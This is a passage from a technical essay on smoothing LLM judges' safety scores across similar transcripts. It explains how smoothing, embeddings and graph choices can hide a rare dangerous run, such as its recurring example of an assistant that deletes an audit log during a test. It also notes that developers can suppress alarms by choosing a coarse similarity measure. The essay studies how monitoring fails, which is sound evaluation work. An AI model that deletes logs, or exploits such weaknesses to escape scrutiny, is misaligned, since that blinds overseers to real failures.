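Dividing the link weights by the number of neighbours largely removes this effect. The divisor becomes 1 + λn/(n − 1), which is close to 1 + λ when the group is large. For the five transcripts it is 1.5 instead of 3, so the score of 6 becomes 5.33 and still raises an alarm. Two programs with the same reported λ could therefore produce different alarms for the same transcripts if only one of them divides the weights.

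Zhou and colleagues normalise differently, dividing each score by the square root of its transcript's degree before comparing neighbours. This can change scores that already agree. Suppose three transcripts form a chain, with the middle one linked to both ends, and all three have a raw score of 5. With λ = 1, their method gives the middle transcript 5.69 and the others 4.51, so the two end transcripts no longer trigger alarms. This distortion may matter little when a program only picks the most likely class for each item, but it makes the method a poor fit for scores compared with a fixed threshold.

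### What a choice of λ assumes

Zhou and colleagues set the neighbours' share of each update to 0.99, which corresponds to λ = 99 in their normalised version. This makes sense when only a few items have labels, since most starting values contain no information. In a group of near-duplicates that all have raw scores, the same setting would remove about 99% of every difference between their scores.

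A more suitable λ depends on how much of the variation in a group is the judge's error. Suppose that the judge's errors are independent with a variance of σ², and that the transcripts' correct scores vary around the group mean with a variance of s². The share of each difference to keep, if the aim is the smallest average squared error, is

s² / (s² + σ²)

Setting this equal to 1/(1 + λn) gives λ = σ²/(ns²). With five transcripts, λ = 0.4 is right if the judge's errors have twice the variance of the real differences, for example if σ is 2 points and s is about 1.4.

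*Label Propagation with Weak Supervision* (Pukdee, Sam and colleagues, 2022) applies similar reasoning to individual labels. One of its methods weights each source's label by 1 divided by its estimated error variance, so unreliable labels have less influence. For an LLM judge, this would mean giving more weight to the average of several readings than to a single one.

Both calculations use typical errors and differences. A model that nearly always behaves well but occasionally does something catastrophic has a small s² for most groups, so the formula gives strong smoothing even though the rare exception matters most. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, and no λ can correct an error that the whole group shares.

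### Adding a human-checked score

Suppose a person reads the first of the five transcripts and gives it a 7 instead of the judge's 2. The transcript becomes an anchor with a score of 7, and the program applies the same update formula to the other four. The table compares this case with smoothing without an anchor and with a case where the person confirms the judge's 2.

| Transcript | Raw score | Smoothed, no anchor | First fixed at 7 | First fixed at 2 |
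|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3.33 | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.00 | 5.05 | 3.62 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.67 | 4.71 | 3.29 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.67 | 5.71 | 4.29 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.33 | 5.38 | 3.95 |

Without an anchor, smoothing removes both alarms. Anchoring one transcript to a human score of 7 triggers alarms on three of the other four, including the second, whose raw score was only 4. If the human instead confirms the score of 2, all four of the other scores fall.

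Anchors also change what happens at very large λ. Without an anchor, the five scores approach their mean of 4. With the first transcript fixed at 7, the other four approach 7 regardless of the judge's scores.

In a group where every transcript links to every other with a weight of 1, adding up the update formula over the unanchored transcripts gives

mean smoothed score = (mean raw score + λa) / (1 + λ)

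where a is the anchor's score and both means leave out the anchor itself. The size of the group does not appear. If 999 transcripts have a raw score of 2, one anchor has a score of 10 and λ is 0.7, all 999 rise to 5.3 and trigger the alarm. That would be valuable if the judge had missed the same failure in every transcript, but very misleading if the anchor were the only bad run. In a sparser graph, an anchor has most of its influence on transcripts a few links away.

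Human scores can be wrong too, so it may be unwise to hold them completely fixed. Zhu and colleagues suggest moving a doubtful label to an extra node attached to the item, which pulls the item's score towards the label without forcing it to match. Giving human scores a larger weight than the judge's scores in the first term of the objective has the same effect.

### How wrong can a smoothed score be?

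Pukdee and colleagues derived a limit on the error that remains after propagation. They start from the update formula and compare each score with the correct one. If tᵢ is the correct score of transcript i, then

|fᵢ − tᵢ| ≤ (|yᵢ − tᵢ| + λ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ|fⱼ − tⱼ| + λ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ|tⱼ − tᵢ|) / (1 + λdᵢ)

The bracketed terms are the judge's original error, the errors left in the neighbours' smoothed scores, and the real differences between the transcript and its neighbours. Pukdee and colleagues work with yes-or-no labels, but this inequality follows from the update formula alone, so it also holds for scores from 0 to 10.

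The fourth transcript in the example, which has a raw score of 6, shows how much the inequality's limit on error depends on its last term. If all five transcripts really deserve a 4, there are no real differences between them, and the limit on the smoothed score's error is 0.97. Smoothing reduces the actual error from 2 to 0.67. If the judge was right about all five, the real differences raise the limit to 1.95, and smoothing increases the actual error from 0 to 1.33.

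The full result sorts items by their distance from the nearest anchor. Ring 1 contains the items directly linked to an anchor, ring 2 those two links away, and so on. For ring k, let

- Nₖ be the number of items in the ring
- eₖ be the average error of their starting scores
- sₖ be the total real difference across their links, with heavier links counting more
- Iₖ be the total weight of links inward to ring k − 1
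- Oₖ be the total weight of links outward to ring k + 1

Pukdee and colleagues use a parameter μ that acts as 1/λ, so a large μ means weak smoothing. They define

cₖ = (sₖ + μNₖeₖ) / (Iₖ + μNₖ)

γₖ = Oₖ / (Iₖ + μNₖ)

The first quantity, cₖ, combines the two sources of error. With very weak smoothing it is close to eₖ, the error of the starting scores. With very strong smoothing it approaches sₖ/Iₖ, which is large when linked items often deserve different scores. The second, γₖ, compares the ring's links away from the anchors with its links towards them. The contributions from ring k and the rings beyond it add up to

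bₖ = cₖ + γₖcₖ₊₁ + γₖγₖ₊₁cₖ₊₂ + …

and the average error in ring k, written Eₖ, satisfies

Eₖ ≤ C(b₁ + b₂ + … + bₖ)

for some constant C. The sum has more terms for rings further from the anchors, so the guarantee gets weaker with distance.

The direction of the links can matter more than distance. Suppose three rings each have c = 0.1, and C is 1. If every γ is 0.5, the limits on the average error are about 0.18, 0.33 and 0.43 from the inside out. If every γ is 2, they are 0.7, 1.0 and 1.1. On a scale from 0 to 1, an error limit of 1 or more guarantees nothing. A graph with a few anchors and many transcripts fanning out from them would resemble the second case.

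In the formula, extra links shorten the distance to an anchor, but links between transcripts that deserve different scores increase sₖ. Pukdee and colleagues advise relying more on the starting scores when these are about as accurate as the links, since a larger μ reduces both cₖ and γₖ. This is a reason to keep λ small for a judge's scores unless there is good evidence that near-duplicates deserve the same score.

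The guarantee is hard to use because calculating sₖ and eₖ requires the correct labels. Pukdee and colleagues leave open how best to estimate these two values from a small sample. They also assume that the anchors are right, and that errors are spread fairly evenly between the items in a ring that link inward and those that link outward. Most importantly for safety evaluations, the limit applies to a ring's average error. An average error of 0.01 across 100 transcripts could mean that one dangerous transcript has a completely wrong score and the other 99 have perfect scores.

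### Very few anchors

Label propagation can also fail when it fills in missing scores from only a few labelled items. *Semi-Supervised Learning with the Graph Laplacian* (Nadler, Srebro and Zhou, 2009) examines the case where the number of labelled items stays fixed and the number of unlabelled ones grows without limit. If the items vary in two or more dimensions, the propagated scores become almost constant, with a narrow spike at each labelled item, so the labels provide almost no information about the rest of the collection.

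This happens because narrow spikes can add little to the total squared slope, which label propagation minimises. Suppose the score rises by 1 within a distance r of an anchor. The slope is about 1/r, so the squared slope is about 1/r². In d dimensions, the spike fills a volume proportional to rᵈ, so its total squared slope is proportional to rᵈ⁻². In three dimensions, a spike a tenth as wide has a tenth of the total, so the total is smallest when the score changes only right beside the anchor. In one dimension, a narrower spike has a larger total, so the solution joins the labelled points with gradual slopes. In two dimensions, the spike has to be a different shape, but its total also shrinks towards zero.

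Nadler and colleagues propagated labels through 3,000 points in two overlapping clusters, starting with two points labelled −1 in one cluster and two labelled +1 in the other. Nearly all the propagated scores were very close to zero, and classifying points by the sign of their score was wrong 45% of the time. A better-chosen threshold gave sensible results, so the scores still contained useful information about which points belonged together. If a safety team used a fixed threshold of 5, almost every transcript could fall on the same side of it, even if the scores ranked the transcripts reasonably well.

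Replacing the fixed labels with a penalty for departing from them doesn't prevent an almost constant solution if the penalty applies only to the labelled items. Having a raw score for every transcript helps, because such a solution would then have to depart from thousands of raw scores. The random walk can also stop at any transcript instead of continuing until it reaches an anchor. This protection weakens as λ grows, because walks become longer and each transcript's own score counts for less.

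### Repeated averaging without the raw scores

A simpler procedure replaces each score with the average of its neighbours' scores and repeats this without using the raw scores again. For the five transcripts, the first round turns 2, 4, 3, 6 and 5 into 4.5, 4, 4.25, 3.5 and 3.75. The transcript with the highest raw score now has the lowest score, because its average leaves out its own 6. After the second round, all five scores are within 0.13 of the mean.

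More rounds push every connected group towards a single value, however different its transcripts are. In an irregular graph, that value is a weighted mean in which transcripts with more or heavier links count for more. Some graphs never settle, though. For example, two transcripts that link only to each other, with scores of 2 and 8, swap scores in every round. Raghavan and colleagues met a similar problem in community detection and solved it by updating nodes one after another instead of all at once.

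Stopping after a few rounds limits the damage, but the number of rounds then becomes another setting to choose. Bengio and colleagues describe an early random-walk method whose performance depended heavily on this number. The update formula derived above avoids the problem by including the raw score in every round, so it can run for as long as necessary and still settle at the same compromise.

This works only if yᵢ remains the judge's original score. If a team saves its smoothed scores and later uses them as yᵢ, the program smooths them twice. In the five-transcript example, a second run divides the distances from the mean by 3 again, so the transcript the judge originally scored 6 drops from 4.67 to 4.22.

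## When do near-identical transcripts deserve the same score?

Smoothing applies an old principle, that like cases deserve like treatment. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) links it to Aristotle's idea of "justice as consistency". Its best-known form in machine learning is individual fairness, which Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, define with a distance d(x, y) that is small when two people are alike for the decision in question. A decision rule M gives each person a set of probabilities over the possible outcomes. It is fair if

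D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

for every pair of people, where D measures the gap between their probabilities. Two people who are almost equally creditworthy, for example, must have almost the same chance of getting a loan.

The argument for consistency is especially strong for scores, because inconsistent scores prove that the judge made an error even if nobody knows the right answer. If two transcripts both deserve a score of t and the judge gives them y₁ and y₂, then

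|y₁ − t| + |y₂ − t| ≥ |y₁ − y₂|

A judge that gives them 2 and 8 must be wrong by at least 3 points on one of them.

People can also exploit inconsistency. NPR's *Tiny Changes Let False Claims About COVID-19, Voting Evade Facebook Fact Checks* (2020) describes an analysis by the advocacy group Avaaz of 1,776 posts that Facebook's fact-checking partners had found false or misleading. Facebook had put no warning label on 738 of them. Some differed from labelled posts only in their font, background or cropping. Facebook said the findings didn't accurately reflect its actions.

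But if the two transcripts deserve different scores, t₁ and t₂, the total error need only be |y₁ − y₂| − |t₁ − t₂|. If the 2 and the 8 are both right, pulling them together introduces error. The argument therefore works only if every pair with a small d deserves similar scores. Dwork and colleagues assume such a distance is available, and call justifying that assumption one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They also note that treating everyone identically always satisfies their rule. Likewise, a judge that gave every transcript a 2 would be perfectly consistent but couldn't distinguish safe transcripts from unsafe ones.

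### How to build the graph

Building a similarity graph takes four steps, and each can hide a single important action. Suppose a team runs the disk-space test 50 times. Each run has about 100 messages, and in one run the assistant deletes the audit log.

The first step is to turn each transcript into an embedding, a list of numbers produced by an encoder. Encoders accept a limited amount of text, so a program may have to cut a long transcript short, which could remove the deletion. It could instead embed each message separately and average the results, but then replacing one message in 100 moves the average by only a hundredth of the difference between the old and new messages' embeddings. Embedding just the tool calls would make the deletion stand out more but would miss dangerous advice in the assistant's replies. Embedding just the prompt would give all 50 runs the same embedding.

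The second step is to measure how far apart the embeddings are. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If every embedding has length 1, it converts directly to ordinary distance:

‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2 cos(x, y)

Even if the deletion message's embedding is orthogonal to that of the message it replaces, the two transcripts' averaged embeddings would typically have a cosine similarity above 0.999. A harmless run with different wording throughout could easily have a lower similarity.

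Third, the program decides which transcripts to link. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007) describes the main rules:

- A cutoff rule links every pair closer than a fixed distance. An unusual transcript may have no links, in which case it keeps its raw score. *Incorporating Fairness in Neighborhood Graphs for Fair Spectral Clustering* (2025) recommends this rule when items are evenly spread. Evaluation transcripts usually aren't, since tight groups of repeats sit alongside one-off conversations.
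- A k-nearest-neighbour rule links each transcript to its k closest matches, however far away they are. Even a transcript unlike any other gets k neighbours.
- A mutual k-nearest-neighbour rule links two transcripts only if each is among the other's k closest matches.

Suppose k is 10 and the run with the deletion lies just outside a tight group of the other 49. Its ten closest matches are all harmless runs, but each of those has ten closer matches inside the group. The ordinary rule links the dangerous run to ten harmless ones, while the mutual rule leaves it unlinked. If the embedding places the dangerous run in the middle of the group, both rules will link it to harmless runs.

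The last step sets the weights. A common formula is

wᵢⱼ = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / (2h²))

where h controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. Petersen and colleagues combine a formula of this kind with a cutoff. Since closer pairs get heavier links, a dangerous run is pulled hardest towards harmless ones when a single tool call is all that separates them.

*Lecture Notes on Spectral Graph Methods* (2016) calls such settings "knobs" to play with. Here they determine which transcripts can change each other's scores, so a team should report them along with λ.

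### Evidence that similar prompts get similar behaviour

Models often respond alike to similar prompts. Thee Ho asked a range of models whether they would say statements about topics such as risk-taking and politics, then predicted each answer from the answers to the most similar statements. The predictions correlated strongly with the real answers, in some cases above 0.85. Excluding statements whose similarity to the target statement was above 0.9 lowered those high correlations by only about 0.02, but correlations that started below 0.7 fell by about 0.10.

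Ho then put the words "Hitler mode:" before each question. For most models, answers to the nearest ordinary questions poorly predicted answers to the prefixed ones. The average similarity to the nearest ordinary question also fell from about 0.9 to 0.7, so a similarity cutoff could have removed many of the misleading links. The prefix lowered similarity this much because the questions were short. The same two words in a transcript of 100 messages would barely change its embedding.

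Further evidence comes from routers, programs that choose which language model should answer a query. *Rethinking Predictive Modeling for LLM Routing* (2025) found that the rankings of models on two queries were more similar when the queries' embeddings were closer. The correlation between distance and agreement was −0.815 on one set of questions and −0.875 on another. According to *The Routing Plateau* (2026), a query's nearest neighbours predict which models will answer correctly about as well as trained routers do.

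Much of this success may come from recognising the type of task. In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026), over 95% of a query's 100 nearest neighbours belonged to the same task family, and choosing the best model for each family gave competitive results. Smoothing overrides the scores of individual runs, so it requires a stronger assumption than that similar prompts have similar outcomes on average.

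### Text embeddings and opposite meanings

Text embeddings often place a sentence close to its negation. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. With one encoder, the sentence had a cosine similarity of 0.82 to the paraphrase and 0.94 to the negation. The weight formula with h = 0.3 turns these into weights of 0.14 and 0.51, so the sentence with the opposite meaning would have nearly four times as much influence as the paraphrase. The negation was closer than the paraphrase for eight of the nine encoders in this comparison, and the two were equally close for the ninth.

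Cao also tested many sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. In about 52% of the pairs rated roughly equivalent, the encoders placed the first sentence closer to its own negation than to the second sentence. This happened even in about 23% of the pairs with the highest ratings.

A negation can have even less effect in a longer text. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a 44-word sentence about research grants as an example. Adding "very well" to "may be available" produced a cosine of 0.96 with the original. When one of the two sentences was negative, the cosine was 0.98.

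Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, found the same weakness in a working system for AI agents. The system used cosine similarity to check whether a rewritten instruction kept its meaning, and raised an alarm if the cosine fell below 0.60. It missed all 56 edits that broke the meaning, which all scored at least 0.83. One edit changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" for patients with chest tightness, and scored 0.96. The check did worst on changes to quantities and on edits that weakened "must" to "should".

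According to Frias, this happens because reversing an instruction often takes one word, while restating it faithfully can change nearly every word. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared the same number of words with the original, the two best encoders told them apart fairly well, scoring 0.79 to 0.90 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A good encoder might therefore help with tests built from templates, whose versions share most of their wording. But Frias used short texts and only ten pairs in each condition, and one changed word is much harder to detect in a long transcript.

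### The same prompt can produce different behaviour

Even identical prompts can lead to transcripts that deserve different scores. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five random seeds (numbers that start the random sampling) at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests got more than one label. At temperature zero, 5% to 12% still did.

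Some of those changes came from the judge. Larsen looked at requests to which a model gave exactly the same reply five times at temperature zero. The judge's labels still varied for 1 of 643 such requests with Llama 3.1 8B and for 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5 7B. For these two models, counting only replies on which two judges agreed reduced the share of requests with mixed labels from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen warns that this comparison doesn't cleanly separate the judge's errors from real changes in the model's replies, but a large part of the variation seems to be real.

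The variation also depended heavily on the topic. With Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of copyright requests were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 replies got the same label, while none of the 15 self-harm requests were unstable. Since the best smoothing strength falls as real variation rises, copyright requests would need much weaker smoothing than self-harm requests.

Agents also vary between runs, and automated software tests can measure this without an LLM judge. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 tasks. One agent had a 52.9% chance of solving a task at least once in five attempts, but only a 15.5% chance of solving it every time, so 37.4% of groups of five runs would contain both successes and failures. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and setting the temperature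 to zero didn't make the results more stable.

Two other benchmarks show similar differences between runs. In *AgentLens* (2026), one agent attempted 32 test cases five times each and passed 16 on some runs but not others. Most of the variation in its overall score came from whether it completed the task rather than the judge. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), the same model scored 0.80 and 0.10 on different runs of an expense-claim task.

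An embedding of the whole transcript should reflect many of these differences, since a refusal has little text in common with a detailed harmful answer. Graphs that link runs just because they share a prompt are more likely to hide them. But even a good embedding of the full text may not separate two runs in which the agents do almost exactly the same things and only one deletes the log.

### Small edits that reverse the right answer

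Some safety tests contain near-identical prompts that call for opposite responses. For example, XSTest, which tests whether models refuse too much, has safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones (*Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, 2026). *Membrane* (2026) used a language model to write a harmless counterpart to each HarmBench request, with a similar topic and style, so that a defence system for AI agents could record when such a request is safe. The paired prompts in *Safety for Whom?* (2026) mention the same event or institution, but one prompt in each pair asks for a factual explanation and the other for persuasion.

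The model's replies to such a pair may be nearly identical too. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) tested models on questions and their negated versions. Depending on the model, the answer changed in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases. So the same reply can be right in one transcript and wrong in another that differs by a single word.

In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) tested whether judges notice a single unsafe turn in an otherwise safe conversation. They took 100 safe spoken dialogues of three to ten turns and had GPT-4o rewrite one turn at a time. The new turns covered eight categories, including harassment and deception, at five levels of severity, from barely noticeable unease to explicit violence. They synthesised speech for each new turn. This produced 24,000 unsafe dialogues, each identical to a safe original except for one turn.

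Five people then rated a sample of 100 unsafe and 60 safe dialogues, and one turn was usually enough to change their verdict. On average they recognised 97% of the unsafe dialogues, and 90% of those at the mildest level, but they also called 15% of the safe ones unsafe.

The AI judges scored each dialogue from 0 to 1, where 1 was safest. Ivry and Watanabe calculated how far the average score fell below that of the safe originals at each of five severity levels, and used the smallest drop as a measure of sensitivity. Llama 3.1 8B, given an exact transcript, had a sensitivity of 0.457. Three audio models reached 0.23 to 0.28, each with the input that worked best for it.

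The paper's second comparison covers six audio models and gives mostly lower figures. With text input, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a sensitivity of 0.08, less than one point on a scale from 0 to 10. MiniCPM-o 4.5 had −0.126, so for at least one level of severity it rated the unsafe dialogues as safer than the originals. The exact figures are uncertain, because Qwen2-Audio's sensitivity with text input is 0.229 in one comparison and −0.015 in the other.

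Small changes to the input also had large effects. Llama's sensitivity changed by an average of 0.31 depending on whether the unsafe turn came first or last. With transcripts from a speech recogniser instead of exact ones, its sensitivity fell from 0.457 to 0.282, even though the recogniser got only about 2% of the words in unsafe turns wrong. Ivry and Watanabe suggest that the evidence of danger lies in a few words, so a small transcription error can remove it.

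A similarity graph would probably link each safe dialogue to its unsafe versions. A six-turn dialogue has 240 of them, one for each combination of turn, category and severity. With so many unsafe neighbours, smoothing would pull the safe dialogue's score towards theirs, whereas when unsafe transcripts are rare, it pulls their scores towards those of the safe ones.

Facebook faced the same problem with images. Meta's *Using AI to detect COVID-19 misinformation and exploitative content* (2020) describes SimSearchNet, software that finds near-exact copies of images that fact-checkers have rated false. The post includes an image that closely resembles a false one but should not get a warning label, because its banner contains no misinformation. The false claim was that COVID-19 was found in toilet paper, according to TheWrap's *Facebook labeled 50 million coronavirus posts as misinformation in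 April*. According to the website techyes, the similar image's banner had text denying this.

Changing the cutoff would not solve this problem, because a strict one misses cropped or recoloured copies of false posts, like those Avaaz found, and a loose one also catches the true banner. Meta says a later version, SimSearchNet++, uses text recognition to check matches between images that contain words. For agents, a similar check could compare the recorded tool calls before two transcripts are linked.

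### Learning which differences matter

A similarity measure can also learn to ignore some differences and magnify others. Petersen and colleagues describe a distance of the form

d² = (x − x′)ᵀA(x − x′)

where the matrix A gives little weight to directions that should not affect the decision and more weight to those that should. Suppose that rewording a report moves a transcript's embedding by 2 units in a direction related to style, and deleting the audit log moves it by 0.2 units in a direction related to destructive commands. By ordinary distance, the run with the deletion is ten times closer to the original than the reworded run is. If A multiplies squared differences in style by 0.01 and squared differences in destructiveness by 100, the distances become 0.2 and 2, and the reworded run is now the closer one.

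Cosine similarity is a sum with one term for each dimension of the embedding, and Cao's method uses examples to find a weight for each term. Each example is a sentence with its paraphrase and its negation. The method calculates how much each dimension helps to place the paraphrase closer than the negation to the original sentence, then gives the most helpful dimensions more weight. The encoder doesn't change, so other tasks can still use the original embeddings. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) instead trains the encoder further, on examples that a language model generated.

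A safety team could build examples from its transcripts, each with an original run, a copy with a different username and a copy with one added destructive command. The similarity measure should place the first copy close to the original and the second far away. It might still miss dangerous actions that nobody thought to include. The team also shouldn't use the judge's own scores to decide which differences matter, because if those scores don't reflect deleted logs, the measure won't either.

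A similarity check that works on one set of texts may not work on another. Frias tried to fix the cosine check by also considering how many words the two texts shared, then tuned the revised check on one set of texts and tested it on two others. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%, averaged over faithful and meaning-breaking edits. The revised check scored 75% on the first test set but 53% on the second, which came from a separate writing session.

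People can also judge pairs directly. Petersen and colleagues allow a graph in which a link means that an annotator thinks two cases deserve the same treatment. Judging every pair would take a lot of work, since 10,000 transcripts form about 50 million pairs. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) proposes asking a panel of experts to rate a small sample of pairs, but acknowledges that a sample can't guarantee fairness for every pair.

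### Who decides what counts as similar?

Whether a difference between transcripts should affect the score depends on the purpose of the test, so no encoder can determine it. Changing the user's name should not affect a judgment of whether deleting an audit log was dangerous, but in a test for discrimination, the name may be the only difference that matters. A tool such as Petri, which scores many dimensions, may therefore need several similarity graphs for the same transcripts.

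*Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) raises the same question about individual fairness and mentions a human arbiter as one possible answer. *The Fairness Field Guide* points out that the people who set the policy must define the distance, which is not simple. Dwork and colleagues expect that an outside body, such as a regulator or a civil rights organisation, would often set or propose the distance. They want it to be public and open to continual revision, partly so that nobody has to trust the company making the decisions.

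That concern also applies when AI developers evaluate their own models. A developer who wants to release a model benefits from fewer alarms, and a coarse measure of similarity can remove alarms without changing the judge or the rubric. Choosing and publishing the measure before scoring would make this harder. Outside experts could then check a sample of linked pairs, especially those whose tool calls differ, and say whether the two transcripts in each pair deserve the same score.

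## Has propagation made scores better where it has been tried?

A direct test of score smoothing would need an LLM judge's safety scores, a similarity graph of the transcripts, and human labels to show whether smoothing improved the scores. No published study appears to combine all three, although a few come close. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) spreads labels that mark the better of two replies, then trains models on them. Four people compared 250 pairs of replies. The models trained on spread labels beat those trained on 50,000 original labels under one training method and lost to them under another. *Graph-based Confidence Calibration for Large Language Models* (2024) estimates how far to trust a model's answers, but tests this on correctness, not safety. *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (2024)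 uses nearest neighbours to label prompts for a new test set, but does not change the judge's scores.

The evidence therefore comes from studies of related problems. Li and colleagues' study of simulated students is the closest in method because it smoothed a language model's own scores over a graph. Smoothing roughly halved the scores' average distance from experts' scores. An experiment by Petersen and colleagues on toxic comments is closer in subject and uses the same objective on a large set of near-duplicates. Studies of noisy topic and spam labels are less relevant because all mistakes there are about equally serious. A system for moderating advertisements uses an LLM's verdicts on harmful content, but it copies them instead of averaging them. Research on exam grades and on phrases such as "very likely" shares only parts of the method.

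### More consistent verdicts on toxic comments

Petersen and colleagues first trained BERT, an early language model, on 155,618 online comments to tell toxic ones from harmless ones. The classifier learned to associate words such as "gay" with toxicity, because abusive comments often contain them. The same sentence could therefore get a different verdict depending on which group it mentioned.

The test set had about 8,190 comments. About 4,550 contained at least one of 50 identity words, and the researchers made 50 altered copies of each, one per word. They then smoothed the classifier's outputs for all 235,690 comments together, more than 96% of which were altered copies. Their distance measure had been trained to ignore identity words, using examples that covered 25 of the 50. Smoothing the whole set took three to four hours on a desktop computer, so computing time is unlikely to stop a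 safety team from trying this.

Before smoothing, 61.4% of comments kept the same verdict whichever identity word they contained. Afterwards, 83.5% did with the plain method and 84.4% with a version that normalises the link weights. Balanced accuracy, the average of the classifier's accuracy on toxic comments and its accuracy on harmless ones, fell from 80.9% to 80.3% with both versions. A second experiment, on guessing people's occupations from their biographies, had a similar result. With normalised weights, the share of guesses that stayed the same when names and pronouns were changed rose from 94.2% to 98.8%, and balanced accuracy fell from 84.6% to 83.4%.

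Smoothing made the classifier much more consistent and slightly less accurate. The drop in accuracy is a little surprising, because some of the inconsistent verdicts must have been mistakes. If those mistakes had been mostly random, averaging over 50 copies should have corrected many of them. Instead, smoothing must have spoiled about as many verdicts as it corrected. Perhaps many of the identity words led the classifier to misjudge harmless comments. It would then have got most copies of some comments wrong, and smoothing would have spread the mistake to the rest.

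The conditions were also better than a safety team could expect. Each altered copy differed from its original in a word that the researchers had decided in advance should not matter, whereas two runs of an agent can differ anywhere. The researchers chose the smoothing strength and distance cutoff using a validation set with known labels. They found that nearby settings worked about as well, but a team that relies on its judge because it has few human labels would have trouble finding good settings to begin with. Finally, about 3,640 of the test comments contained no identity word and had no altered copies. Smoothing may have changed these less, which would have helped keep the overall accuracy steady.

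A smaller experiment by the same group shows why the cutoff matters. A neural network rated 663 words and 94 personal names as positive or negative, and the aim was to give all the names similar ratings. Enforcing Dwork and colleagues' fairness rule on every pair, including very dissimilar ones, gave 89.4% accuracy in one comparison. Smoothing only between close neighbours kept accuracy at 95% and still satisfied the rule for every pair of names. Most of the lost accuracy came from constraints between barely related items, which is a good reason to leave distant transcripts unlinked.

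### What an average can't show about rare cases

Balanced accuracy can stay nearly unchanged even if the classifier misses more toxic comments. Suppose it originally caught 75% of toxic comments and cleared 86.8% of harmless ones, for an average of 80.9%. If smoothing changed these figures to 70% and 90.6%, the average would be 80.3%, as Petersen and colleagues measured, but the number of missed toxic comments would have risen by a fifth. Smoothing could also have reduced the number missed. They give no separate error rate for toxic comments, so the published figures don't show which happened.

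Ordinary accuracy is worse, because it gives rare cases hardly any weight. If 100 of 10,000 transcripts are dangerous, and a judge flags all 100 along with 495 harmless ones, its accuracy is 95.05%. Smoothing that removed 400 of the false flags and 60 of the correct ones would raise accuracy to 98.45%, even though the evaluation would then miss most of the dangerous transcripts. Balanced accuracy would at least fall, from 97.5% to about 69.5%.

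But balanced accuracy can still hide a failure to catch one unusual kind of danger. If one toxic comment in 100 were of a kind that the classifier used to catch and that smoothing always clears, balanced accuracy would fall by only half a point, less than it fell in the toxicity experiment. To detect this, a team would have to count errors separately for each kind of failure it cares about, with enough human-checked examples of each.

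Average error has the same weakness, as a study of exam grading illustrates. In *Short answer grading with sentence similarity and a few given grades*, Desmarais, Bakhtiari and colleagues propose that a teacher grade 15 answers to each question and let a program estimate the rest. The program measures how similar each answer is to a reference answer. It estimates a new answer's grade as a weighted average of the 15 known grades, giving the most weight to answers about as similar to the reference as the new one. The method uses no graph, and two answers can count as neighbours without resembling each other if they are equally similar to the reference.

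The researchers tried this on 2,273 answers to 80 computer science questions, graded from 0 to 5. The root-mean-square error, which gives large mistakes extra weight, was 0.717. The best earlier method in their comparison had an error of 0.732 and needed more work to train. However, the correlation between the estimated and real grades was only 0.550, compared with up to 0.897 for earlier methods.

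Desmarais and colleagues consider correlation unreliable here, because on many questions nearly every student got full marks. In their example, five answers have real grades of 5, 4.5, 5, 5 and 5, and the program estimates 4.91, 4.92, 4.9, 4.9 and 4.9. The correlation is −0.88, but the root-mean-square error is only 0.21, and they argue that such estimates are good.

For a teacher, they probably are, but the only imperfect answer got the highest estimate of the five. Safety scores often have the same pattern, with nearly all transcripts getting about the same score and one transcript deserving a different score. A method could have a very low average error and still rank the dangerous transcript as the safest.

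### How many changes are corrections?

The most useful count comes from *Where LLM Annotators Fail*, which recorded whether each label was right before and after the method changed it. The researchers used five collections of papers and web pages and two types of neural network, which makes ten settings. Across all of them, the method made 4,787 changes:

- 56.8% replaced a wrong label with the right one.
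- 23.0% replaced a right label with a wrong one.
- The remaining 20% or so replaced one wrong label with another.

The method left 1,617 more correct labels than before, spoiling about two correct labels for every five it repaired. That is an improvement when all mistakes are equally bad, as they roughly are in sorting papers by topic. But if every repair in a safety evaluation removed a false alarm and every spoiled label hid a real failure, the method would do more harm than good once a missed failure was more than about two and a half times as bad as a false alarm. Most safety teams would say it is far worse than that.

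Plain smoothing might do worse still, because it moves every score that differs from its neighbours' scores instead of choosing which ones to correct.

The paper also compared how often correct and incorrect labels matched their neighbours' labels. In the CiteSeer collection, a correct label matched 79% of its neighbours' labels on average, and a wrong one matched only 25%. In the DBLP collection the figures were 55% and 41%, so disagreement with neighbours was only weak evidence of a mistake. In the worst example, a cluster in the Cora collection, 96% of the papers belonged to a single class, and the language model labelled none of these correctly. Almost all the neighbouring labels agreed, so the method treated them as reliable.

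A graph has less to improve when the original labels are better. On CiteSeer, 65.4% of GPT-5.4 Mini's labels were right, compared with 71.9% or 72.4% of the final predictions, depending on the network. On PubMed, 86.1% of the original labels were right, but only 80.3% or 81.8% of the final predictions were. The comparison isn't exact, because the language model labelled only a few papers, mostly typical ones, while the final predictions cover the whole collection. Still, it suggests that a graph that improves a poor judge's scores may not improve a good judge's, and may even make them worse.

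### Small gains from smoothing noisy labels

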